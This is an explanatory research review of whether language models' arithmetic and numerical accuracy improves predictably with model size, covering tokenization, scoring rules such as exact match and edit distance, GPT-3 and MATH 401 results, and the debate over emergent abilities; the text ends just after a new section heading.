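# Does arithmetic and numerical accuracy in language models improve predictably with model size?

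## Exact and approximate answers, model size, and how both are measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to predict what comes next. It answers an arithmetic question the way it produces any other text, by generating a likely continuation, so its answer may be exactly right, slightly off or wildly wrong, whereas a pocket calculator follows a fixed procedure and returns the same correct answer every time. Researchers disagree about whether a model's numerical accuracy can be predicted from its size, partly because they score wrong answers differently.

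### How a language model writes a number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, or one or more digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Models write numbers the same way they write words. The number of digits in a token varies, and this choice affects accuracy. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists models such as Mistral and Gemma that split 31415926535 into eleven single digits, and others, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, that split it into 314, 159, 265 and 35.

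With single-digit tokens, a model that correctly answers 4237 + 5487 writes 9, then 7, then 2, then 4. Long addition produces the digits in the opposite order, starting with the units column. There, 7 + 7 = 14, which exceeds 9, so a pupil writes 4 and carries 1 to the next column on the left. The tens column gives 3 + 8 + 1 = 12, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1 again. The hundreds column gives 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 and the thousands column gives 4 + 5 = 9, for a total of 9724. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) sets out the general procedure. If t is the sum of the digits in a column and c is the carry coming into it, the digit to write is the remainder when t + c is divided by 10, and the carry going out is (t + c)/10 rounded down. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that when two numbers are added from right to left, each step needs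 only three inputs: one digit from each number and the carry.

Writing the leading digit first is harder, because that digit can depend on carries from columns further right. In 4237 + 5487, the hundreds digits add up to 6, which is too small to produce a carry even if one arrives from the tens column, so the answer must begin with 9. The example that Baeumel and colleagues give, 147 + 255, is more difficult. Its middle digits add up to 9, so the answer begins with 4 if the units column produces a carry and with 3 if it doesn't. Since 7 + 5 = 12, there is a carry and the total is 402. The computation that produces the 4 must therefore already have taken the units into account. In longer numbers, a run of columns that each add up to 9 can extend this dependence across the whole answer.

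### Size, training compute and loss

Model size means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some model families come in several sizes. Zhou and colleagues used five sizes of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

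Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that hardware performs during training. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a small model trained for a long time can use more compute than a large model trained briefly.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Developers track this stage with the pretraining loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.105, and certainty gives zero. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss measures how well the model predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats it as equivalent to perplexity, another common name for it in this literature. The loss does not cover the later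 reinforcement learning stage, which trains the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), nonetheless calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Such forecasts rest on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate loss to model size, data or training compute. Schaeffer and colleagues use a simple version for illustration: loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α were −0.1, that factor would be about 0.79, a reduction of about a fifth. The curve describes an average over all the text in the test set, and most text contains little arithmetic, so a good forecast of the loss is not enough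 to predict how many additions a model will get right.

Outsiders usually cannot plot accuracy against size for the leading commercial models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral and xAI no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size. The index's accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware and how long it ran, but they have no comparable way to estimate parameter counts.

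Even when the parameter counts are known, comparing an old model with a new one mixes several causes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired model designs and training datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations at equal compute. Both the newer designs and the newer data helped. A newer model can also match a much larger one. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot the loss of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of text against their release dates. This plot shows a trend across generations and doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

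The names of product tiers, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, suggest which model is larger but not how many parameters each has. The clearest evidence about size comes from families of models that share a training recipe and have published parameter counts, but most of these are older or weaker than the commercial models people now use.

### Scoring a wrong answer

Suppose one model answers 4237 + 5487 with 9723 and another with 2724. The correct sum is 9724, so each answer has one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 7000.

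| Measure (one digit per token) | 9723 | 2724 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| Tokens right | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Token edit distance | 1 | 1 |
| Numerical error | 1 | 7000 |
| Relative error | about 0.01% | about 72% |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers in which every digit is right. The grader must still decide what counts as the answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) remove commas before comparing, so 1,234 matches 1234, but 1 234 with a space fails. They also pass a reply that gives the correct number alongside a wrong one. Another grader could reasonably choose different rules and report a different accuracy for the same outputs.

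Per-token accuracy is the probability that one token of the answer is right. Researchers can take it from the model's probabilities or estimate it by counting right and wrong tokens over many answers. If every token had the same probability p of being right, and mistakes were independent, an answer of L tokens would be entirely right with probability p^L. At p = 0.9, that is 66% for a four-token answer and 35% for a ten-token one. Schaeffer and colleagues use this approximation but acknowledge that the independence assumption is false.

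Token edit distance is the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn an answer into the correct one. It is more lenient than a position-by-position comparison when a digit is missing. If the correct answer is 9724 and each digit is a token, the answer 724 has a distance of 1 because it only needs a 9 at the front, even though none of its digits match when compared from the left. The measure also depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If 9724 is split into 972 and 4, and 1854 into 185 and 4, then 1854 is also one edit away, although three of its four digits are wrong.

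Relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the correct value, which is 1/9724 for the first answer and 7000/9724 for the second. Some studies use the same name for a variant. Zhou and colleagues divide the answer by the correct value and take the absolute value of the logarithm of the result. This gives nearly the same figure for small mistakes, but it scores an answer ten times too large and one ten times too small as equally bad, while simple division gives errors of 900% and 90%. A grader can also accept answers within a set tolerance. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, includes a numeric match with a relative error of 0.1 among its measures, and a 10% margin would accept 9723 and reject 2724.

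The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) uses the example of 9724 and 2724 to question whether token edit distance suits arithmetic at all. The objection is reasonable, because the metric counts a 7000-unit mistake as a one-token edit. But relative error has the opposite weakness. A model that got only the last digit of every four-digit total wrong would always have a relative error below 1%, even though none of its answers would be correct.

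### Direct answers, written working and tools

A model can be given the same sum under different conditions. A direct answer is one it gives immediately, without written steps or a calculator. Bie and colleagues ask for one with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The model then has to do all the carrying within the computations that produce the answer's tokens.

In written working, also called chain of thought (CoT), the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses an "Answer Only" prompt for additions and a "Free CoT" prompt that asks for a step-by-step solution. Written working lets the model add from right to left, starting with the units column and noting the carry, then assemble the total from digits it has already written. It also adds steps, each of which can go wrong.

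Many recent models write out intermediate steps by default, sometimes where the user can't see them. An instruction to give only the answer controls what the user sees, so it does not by itself prove that the model answered without intermediate steps.

With tool use, a program such as a calculator or a short script does the calculation. The arithmetic is then as reliable as the program, but the model must still call the tool, pass it the right numbers and copy the result correctly. A model's accuracy with a tool is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy without one, and vice versa.

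### When a near miss will do

If a festival organiser wants to know roughly how many people came over two days, with attendances of 4237 and 5487, an answer of 9723 is as good as the exact total, 9724. An estimate is judged by the size of its error, and relative error is the natural measure.

In a ledger, a total of 9723 is wrong, and it may cause more trouble than 2724. The smaller total is obviously wrong because it is less than either of the numbers added, whereas 9723 looks plausible until somebody checks the last digit. Closeness means nothing for account numbers, since an error in any digit makes the number either invalid or somebody else's. *Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale* (2024) also records edit distance and relative numerical distance, but treats exact accuracy as the most important of its measures because users will tend to prefer the correct answer to a close one.

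Tasks that need exact answers also need reliability, which is the share of tasks a model gets right on every repeated attempt. Because a model's tokens may be sampled at random, it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. An average accuracy of 90% could mean that a model always gets nine sums in ten right and always fails the tenth, or that it gets each sum right nine times in ten. In the first case, users can find out which sums to avoid. If a model gets each sum right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a long task that needs a hundred correct sums without error only about 37% of the time.

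A family of models could thus improve enormously with size and remain unfit for bookkeeping. The improvement could also be unpredictable, as in claims of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models would miss them. Evidence on size and arithmetic is therefore needed for three separate questions: whether accuracy rises with model size, whether anyone can predict the rise from smaller models, and whether it reaches the reliability that the task needs.

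## Accuracy measured across models of different sizes

A direct way to test whether larger models calculate better is to give the same problems to models of several sizes from one family. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, and the results started a debate over whether arithmetic improves gradually or in jumps. Later studies tested other families and harder problems. Larger models usually got more answers right, but the size of the gain varied greatly between families.

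### GPT-3 in eight sizes

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, covers eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Eight of its ten arithmetic tasks are addition or subtraction with two, three, four or five digits. The other two are multiplying two-digit numbers and evaluating short expressions such as 6 + (4 × 8). OpenAI generated 2,000 random problems for each task, put some solved examples in the prompt, and gave credit only for exact answers.

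| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 8% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | under 10% | 26.8% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | 9.3% |
| Five-digit subtraction | under 10% | 9.9% |
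| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Short expressions | under 10% | 21.3% |

The 13-billion-parameter model was the second largest in the family, so no model falls within the thirteenfold gap in size between the two columns. With only two points, we can't tell whether accuracy on three-digit addition jumped at a particular size within that gap or rose steadily across it. There was some early sign of improvement in the smaller model, which got half its two-digit additions right and so had clearly learned something about adding, even though it still failed on 92% of the three-digit ones.

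OpenAI also checked whether the largest model had memorised its answers by searching the training text for the test problems. It found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests an attempt at calculation. But without solved examples in the prompt, the same model's accuracy on three-digit addition dropped from 80% to 34%, and even with them it got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right.

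### Smooth loss, sudden arithmetic

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gives GPT-3's three-digit addition as an example of "abrupt specific capability scaling". Accuracy is below 1% in every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, but reaches 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Loss on general text, by contrast, falls smoothly and predictably as models grow.

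Average loss can fall smoothly even if arithmetic accuracy jumps, because sums are a tiny part of the text over which developers average the loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to zero. The model has gone from poor to perfect at arithmetic, but its average loss has improved by only 0.00002, far too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Their explanation shows that arithmetic accuracy could jump without a visible change in the loss curve, but not that it must jump or at what model size.

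*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) includes the GPT-3 results in a broader catalogue of abilities found in larger models but not in smaller ones. It also reports results on a BIG-bench arithmetic test that combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, with two solved examples given before each problem. Scores stayed close to zero below 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and below 68 billion for LaMDA, a family of models from Google.

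In both families, accuracy stayed flat and then rose, but the rise came at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA, which also needed about five times as much training compute. This difference matters for forecasting, because somebody who had studied only GPT-3 would have put LaMDA's threshold in the wrong place. Wei and colleagues accept this and write that better data could make an ability appear in a smaller model.

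"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" treats an arithmetic ability as emergent even in some cases where the model still gets about nine in ten problems wrong. It puts the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, the size at which GPT-3 got 8% of the additions right. It puts the threshold for four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion, where GPT-3 got about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones right.

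Test conditions can move a threshold much further than a change of model family does. Wei and colleagues also list eight-digit addition by LaMDA models with extra training on such sums. Writing out intermediate steps began to help these models at just 40 million parameters, more than a thousand times fewer than 68 billion, even though the sums were longer. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because the 40 million figure marks where writing out steps starts to beat answering directly, not where accuracy rises above zero. Still, it makes little sense to give a size at which language models learn to add without saying what training they had and whether they could write out intermediate steps.

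Wei and colleagues raised the main objection to their own curves, which is that exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer and so can make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. When they measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks, they found, as the BIG-bench team had, that small models improved even while their scores stayed near zero. They considered the scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, since jumps also appear in classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues later argued the objection much more strongly by re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic with more lenient measures.

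### Eight families and 401 problems

GPT-3 is only one family, and its largest model stands well apart from the rest. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared many more models on a test called MATH 401. The test contains Euler's equation and 16 groups of 25 problems. The problems include sums with numbers up to 10, sums with numbers up to a trillion, products of two numbers up to 100,000, division, powers, logarithms, trigonometry and long expressions with brackets. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.001 of the true value, so a whole-number answer must have every digit right. Models could write out steps, and the grader took the last number they produced.

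The table gives overall accuracy for seven families that the researchers tested in more than one size.

| Family | Accuracy at each size |
|---|---|
| OPT | 6.7B: 14.5%; 13B: 15.2%; 30B: 16.0%; 66B: 20.7%; 175B: 21.7% |
| LLaMA | 7B: 22.0%; 13B: 27.7%; 30B: 30.2%; 65B: 28.4% |
| Galactica | 6.7B: 34.4%; 30B: 45.1%; 120B: 45.1% |
| BLOOM | 1.7B: 5.2%; 3B: 4.2%; 7.1B: 7.2%; 176B: 20.2% |
| BLOOMZ (BLOOM with instruction tuning) | 1.7B: 4.7%; 3B: 8.0%; 7.1B: 12.7%; 176B: 22.4% |
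| GLM | 10B: 15.0%; 130B: 25.9% |
| Flan-T5 | 250M: 2.5%; 780M: 3.7%; 3B: 7.5%; 11B: 3.7% |

In 15 of the 19 steps from one size to the next, the larger model scored higher. This is good evidence that accuracy tends to rise with size, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict by how much. OPT gained 7 percentage points as it grew from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. An eighth family, OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, gained 31 points over the same range, from 11.5% to 42.9%. Unlike the curve for three-digit addition, none of these curves stays flat and then rises sharply, partly because MATH 401 mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, and a model can learn to solve the easy ones first.

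The four exceptions seem to have different causes. LLaMA's fall from 30.2% to 28.4% is a difference of seven problems out of 401, and may be due to chance alone, since a score near 30% on a test this short has a standard error of about 2.3 points. BLOOM's fall from 5.2% to 4.2% is a difference of four problems. The larger Flan-T5 model gave no number in 44% of its replies, compared with 25% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Flan-T5 also has no tokens for some mathematical symbols, including the multiplication and division signs, so it was poorly suited to the test at any size.

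Galactica's 30-billion and 120-billion-parameter models each got 181 problems right, but the larger model's average relative error was 1.30, nearly twice the smaller model's 0.69. Yuan and colleagues cap this error at 10 and assign 10 to any reply without a number. The larger model gave more such replies, which accounts for a little over a third of the difference. The rest comes from wrong answers that were further off on average.

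Yuan and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that 30 billion parameters may be enough for arithmetic. OPT's score rose from 16.0% to 21.7% between 30 and 175 billion parameters. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, scored 84% on the same test, so Galactica still had room to improve at 45%, even if its score had stopped rising there.

The results for individual operations cover only the largest model of each family, so they can't show how accuracy on division or multiplication improves with size within a family. They do show which operations remained difficult for very large models.

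| Model | Add and subtract | Multiply | Divide | Powers | Long expressions | Big numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (size undisclosed) | 99% | 67% | 100% | 50% | 96% | 48% |
| ChatGPT (size undisclosed) | 97% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 68% | 40% |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 83% | 59% | 80% | 36% | 24% | 4% |
| Galactica, 120B | 69% | 43% | 24% | 44% | 24% | 0% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 51% | 48% | 4% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
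| LLaMA, 65B | 44% | 35% | 8% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| OPT, 175B | 33% | 35% | 4% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-NeoX matched or beat OPT in every column with about a ninth of the parameters. All the openly released models, including those with well over 100 billion parameters, failed on large numbers. Even ChatGPT and GPT-4 got all 25 multiplications with numbers up to 100,000 wrong. For 71,786 × 21,638, ChatGPT gave 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468. An error of about 0.12% is small enough for a rough estimate but not for an invoice, which needs the exact figure.

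### Mistakes on easy sums

Higher average accuracy would be more useful if the remaining mistakes were all on hard problems, because people could then trust the model with easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined whether mistakes follow this pattern in ten models from OpenAI's GPT line, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve models from the BLOOM project. One of its five tests was addition with numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with results averaged over 15 phrasings of the question.

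The study measured the difficulty of a sum by counting carries, then converted the count into the percentage of people whom others would expect to get it wrong. Adding 24427 and 7120 takes one carry and rates about 35 on this scale, while adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one rates about 99. "Reliable" in the study's title means that people can anticipate where errors will occur, which is different from getting a task right on every repeated attempt. A model that fails unpredictably on easy sums is unreliable in both senses.

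Models with more parameters and more tuning were more accurate, and accuracy fell as sums needed more carries. But Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found almost no range of difficulty in which a model made no mistakes. Even on the easiest items, no LLaMA model reached 60%. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard problems, and not clearly on easy ones. Someone who sees a model add 50-digit numbers correctly may start using it as a calculator, then get a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" when "3913 + 92 =" might have worked.

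Mistakes on easy sums became rarer in some models but did not disappear. That is a milder finding than the one Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, described to Science Media Centre Spain. He said that larger, more extensively trained models become less reliable on simpler questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list anagrams, geography, science questions and text transformations, but not addition, as the tests where mistakes on easy items were most evident for various model families.

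Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also sorted every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Early models often avoided a question, whereas larger and more heavily tuned ones much more often gave a plausible wrong answer. This is worse for someone adding up accounts, because a refusal at least makes it clear that the sum still needs doing. But the researchers counted any continuation that isn't an answer as avoidant, including explicit refusals. A small model with no instruction tuning may respond to a sum with unrelated text, which would count as avoidance. Part of the decline in avoidance therefore reflects models learning to reply in the expected form rather than becoming less cautious about their own limits.

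Size is probably not the main reason for that decline. The study's raw models, which had only been pretrained, cluster apart from the tuned models, which avoid questions less often and give more wrong answers. BLOOM and LLaMA help separate the effects of size and tuning because they include nine pairs of raw and tuned models with the same number of parameters. The GPT models don't allow this comparison because the later ones received several kinds of tuning, and OpenAI has not confirmed the size of GPT-3.5-turbo or published one for GPT-4.

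In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They describe the examples as anecdotal. The examples can show that a very large model still makes these mistakes, but finding out how often it makes them, or whether a smaller Llama would have made more, requires a fixed set of questions.

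### What else changes with size

Models in one family usually share a design and much of their training text, so if the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 adds better than the 13-billion one, differences in OpenAI's data collection are an unlikely explanation. Comparisons within a family still measure the combined effect of more parameters and more training compute. According to the model details that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compiled, OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens each, whether they had 350 million parameters or 175 billion. On the same amount of text, the largest used about 490 times as much training compute as the 350-million one.

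Training varies more within other model families. Meta trained the two smaller models of the first LLaMA generation on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. LLaMA's accuracy on MATH 401 rose by 2.5 points between 13 and 30 billion parameters, but the larger model had also been trained on 40% more text. Meta trained every size of LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion tokens, which makes it a fairer test of the effect of size.

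Tuning can affect accuracy more than size does. Among the OpenAI models that Yuan and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters, code-davinci-002 scored 21.7% on MATH 401, text-davinci-002 scored 42.9% and text-davinci-003 scored 56.6%. They attribute the first increase to instruction tuning and the second to training on human feedback. The steep GPT curve described above is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of size, because the 42.9% at its upper end comes from one of these tuned models. Before such tuning, a model of that size did no better than OPT. In BLOOM, instruction tuning added 5.5 points to the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points to the 176-billion one, so size would appear to help less in a comparison of tuned models than in one of untuned models.

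Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues tried several prompts and kept each model's best score. LLaMA 65B scored 28.4% when the problem followed a marker that opens an equation in the typesetting language LaTeX, and 4.7% when it followed the word "Calculate:". That difference is more than three times as large as the gain from LLaMA 7B to 65B. Choosing the best prompt for each model is a reasonable way to compare what the models can do, but a user who types the wrong prompt gets much less accurate answers than the table suggests.

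Parameter count predicts accuracy poorly across model families. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 27.2% on MATH 401, higher than OPT with 175 billion and BLOOM with 176 billion. Yuan and colleagues attribute some of the differences between families to how models split numbers, since Galactica and LLaMA treat every digit as a separate token and did comparatively well. They also point to Galactica's training data. Because the families differ in both respects and in others, the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

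Developers of open families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama still release models in several sizes, so outsiders can repeat these comparisons without guessing at parameter counts. Larger models are not always better in these families either. Qwen3.5-0.8B does better at multiplication than Qwen3.5-2B, and Llama-2 13B represents numbers internally no better than Llama-2 7B.

### Whether some numerical skills level off

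A single accuracy score could hide differences in how numerical skills respond to model size. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, proposes dividing these skills into two kinds. "Representational grounding" means connecting a written number with its value, so that a model treats 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal and 9.9 as greater than 9.11. "Procedural grounding" means carrying out a calculation correctly, including on numbers longer than those in training. Ni writes that representational skills appear to improve modestly with scale, while procedural skills often level off unless developers change the model's design or its data.

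The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for the claim about scale is thin. Ni bases the claim on Wei and colleagues and on BIG-bench. The arithmetic in Wei and colleagues is addition, subtraction and multiplication, which Ni classifies as procedural. Accuracy on these tasks rose sharply between the smaller GPT-3 models and the largest, so if anything the example counts against the claim. GPT-3's low score on five-digit sums suggests that the rise stopped well short of mastery, but it doesn't establish a plateau. That would require showing that still larger models fail to improve.

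Ni also ran new tests on three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. The main test, Number Cookbook, covers 17 basic number tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. In every configuration the models did better on representational tasks than on procedural ones, by an average of 19 percentage points on numbers of familiar length and 27 points on longer ones. This is evidence that the two kinds of skill differ in difficulty, but it doesn't show how either changes with model size, because Ni tested only one model from each family.

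Those tests show that which model ranks higher can depend on the scoring rule. On the longer numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an exact answer 50.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 40.2%. But GPT-5.4 got a larger share of individual digits right, 65.2% against 62.0%. The same reversal occurred on numbers of familiar length.

Ni's closest equivalent to a controlled comparison is with Gemini 3, where the amount of reasoning before the answer varied rather than model size. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised exact accuracy on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered it on familiar lengths from 92.5% to 86.4%. The highest setting used about 21 times as many tokens per request. Most of the improvement on longer numbers was in procedural skills, which supposedly level off with scale but improved greatly when the model wrote out more of its working.

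Some of the survey's citations also need checking. Ni credits the BIG-bench paper with evidence that arithmetic accuracy depends far more on how often the numbers occur in training text than on model size, but Yuan and colleagues attribute that finding to a different 2022 paper, by Razeghi and others. Ni's reference for another of the tests, NumericBench, still includes a reminder to verify its authors before submission. Neither problem affects the new measurements, but the claim about scale depends on the cited literature instead. A proper test would give both kinds of task to several sizes of one open model family, with the same tuning and prompts, and compare how quickly accuracy on each improves.

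## Whether sudden gains come from the scoring rule, and whether they can be forecast

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had been improving steadily at smaller sizes too, and that exact-match scoring had hidden the early progress. Their re-scoring of GPT-3's answers supports much of their argument, but it doesn't show how to forecast how many sums the next model will get right. Researchers have mostly tested such forecasts on other tasks.

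### How a smooth curve turns into a steep one

In this argument, the loss on each token of an answer follows the scaling law loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters. As N grows, the loss falls smoothly, so the probability of the right token, p = exp(−loss), rises towards 1. If every token has the same p and mistakes are independent, exact-match accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which approximates the token edit distance if the model writes answers of the right length.

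For an answer of five tokens, the two measures behave very differently:

| Per-token accuracy p | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy, p^5 | Expected edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 0.05 |

The contrast is greater in the rows below the first. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the edit distance drops from 4 to 2.5, but exact accuracy rises only from 0.03% to 3%, which is barely visible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. Most of the visible gain comes when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

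Long answers require much higher accuracy per token. At p = 0.99, a model gets 82% of 20-token answers exactly right. To get 99% right, it needs p of about 0.9995, or one wrong token in 2,000, so the loss per token must fall by a factor of 20. How much larger the model must be depends entirely on α: 400 times larger if α is −0.5, but about ten trillion times larger if α is −0.1. A model family could therefore improve smoothly with size and still never become reliable at long sums through growth alone.

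The derivation assumes that the loss on sums falls smoothly, which a smooth fall in the average loss on general text doesn't guarantee. A strict scoring rule also isn't enough on its own to produce a jump as large as GPT-3's. With α = −0.1, a model that gets 8% of three-digit additions right would reach only 14% after growing from 13 to 175 billion parameters. Reaching 80% requires an α of about −0.93, which means that the loss on those answers fell more than tenfold while the model grew thirteenfold. The formula can fit the jump, but only with a value of α that has to be measured on sums.

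### Re-scoring GPT-3's answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual, so the difference in shape could only come from the scoring. As the formula predicts, each extra digit in the answer added a roughly constant amount to the edit distance and cut exact accuracy by a roughly constant factor.

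Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the effect of using more problems. A model that gets one problem in 1,000 right will score zero on a test of 100 problems about nine times in ten, so a rare ability can look absent. With more problems, they found that all four models did better than chance on both tasks. An ability counts as emergent only if smaller models lack it, and the small GPT-3 models could occasionally do the arithmetic in these two tasks.

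Berti and colleagues object that the chart showing this has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical tests for their claim that the formula matches the data. The logarithmic axis makes sense for showing that small models beat chance, since 0.1% and 1% are indistinguishable on an ordinary one. But a user whose model goes from failing most sums to passing most of them has seen a sudden improvement, whatever the axis. The two largest models tested also differ 26-fold in size, and much of the rise falls between them, so the four points fit either a smooth curve or one with a step somewhere in that gap.

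Outside arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench tasks appeared under two measures, exact string match and multiple-choice grading. They also produced sudden jumps in image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model labelled every picture in a set correctly. This is good evidence that strict scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

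### Whether edit distance tracks exact accuracy

Edit distance is a poor way to judge estimates because it ignores the size of a mistake. This matters less for forecasting exact accuracy, since exact match also ignores size. A forecaster needs a dependable link between the two measures. Under the formula, an edit distance of 0.5 on a five-token answer always corresponds to 59% exact accuracy.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that the link between edit distance and exact accuracy can fail. On a BIG-bench task in which models unscramble words, edit distance improved and then levelled off as training compute grew, while exact accuracy showed the familiar late jump. The two correlated poorly, and edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. Unscrambling words isn't arithmetic, and a wrong answer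 there can contain all the right letters, so the result is a reason to check the link for arithmetic but doesn't prove that it fails there.

The independence assumption is a more direct problem. With p = 0.9 and five tokens, the formula gives 59%. If mistakes always came together in the same few answers, accuracy would be 90%. If no answer ever contained more than one mistake, it would be 50%. Mistakes can easily come together. For example, a model that forgets to carry the 1 in 4996 + 7 writes 4993 instead of 5003, getting three digits wrong. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues defend the formula as a good enough approximation, and Bie and colleagues later found that carry errors in some recent models look largely like independent random failures.

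Researchers don't need to assume that mistakes are independent when they look at a single problem, because the probability that a model produces a particular sequence of tokens is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. But converting the average loss over many problems into an accuracy can still give the wrong accuracy. Suppose a model is certain to get half its sums right and has a 1% chance on each of the others. Its accuracy is 50.5%, but converting its average loss gives 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues make this conversion in an appendix and call it "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". The error matters in practice because arithmetic tests usually mix easy sums with hard ones.

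### When errors shrink before answers become exact

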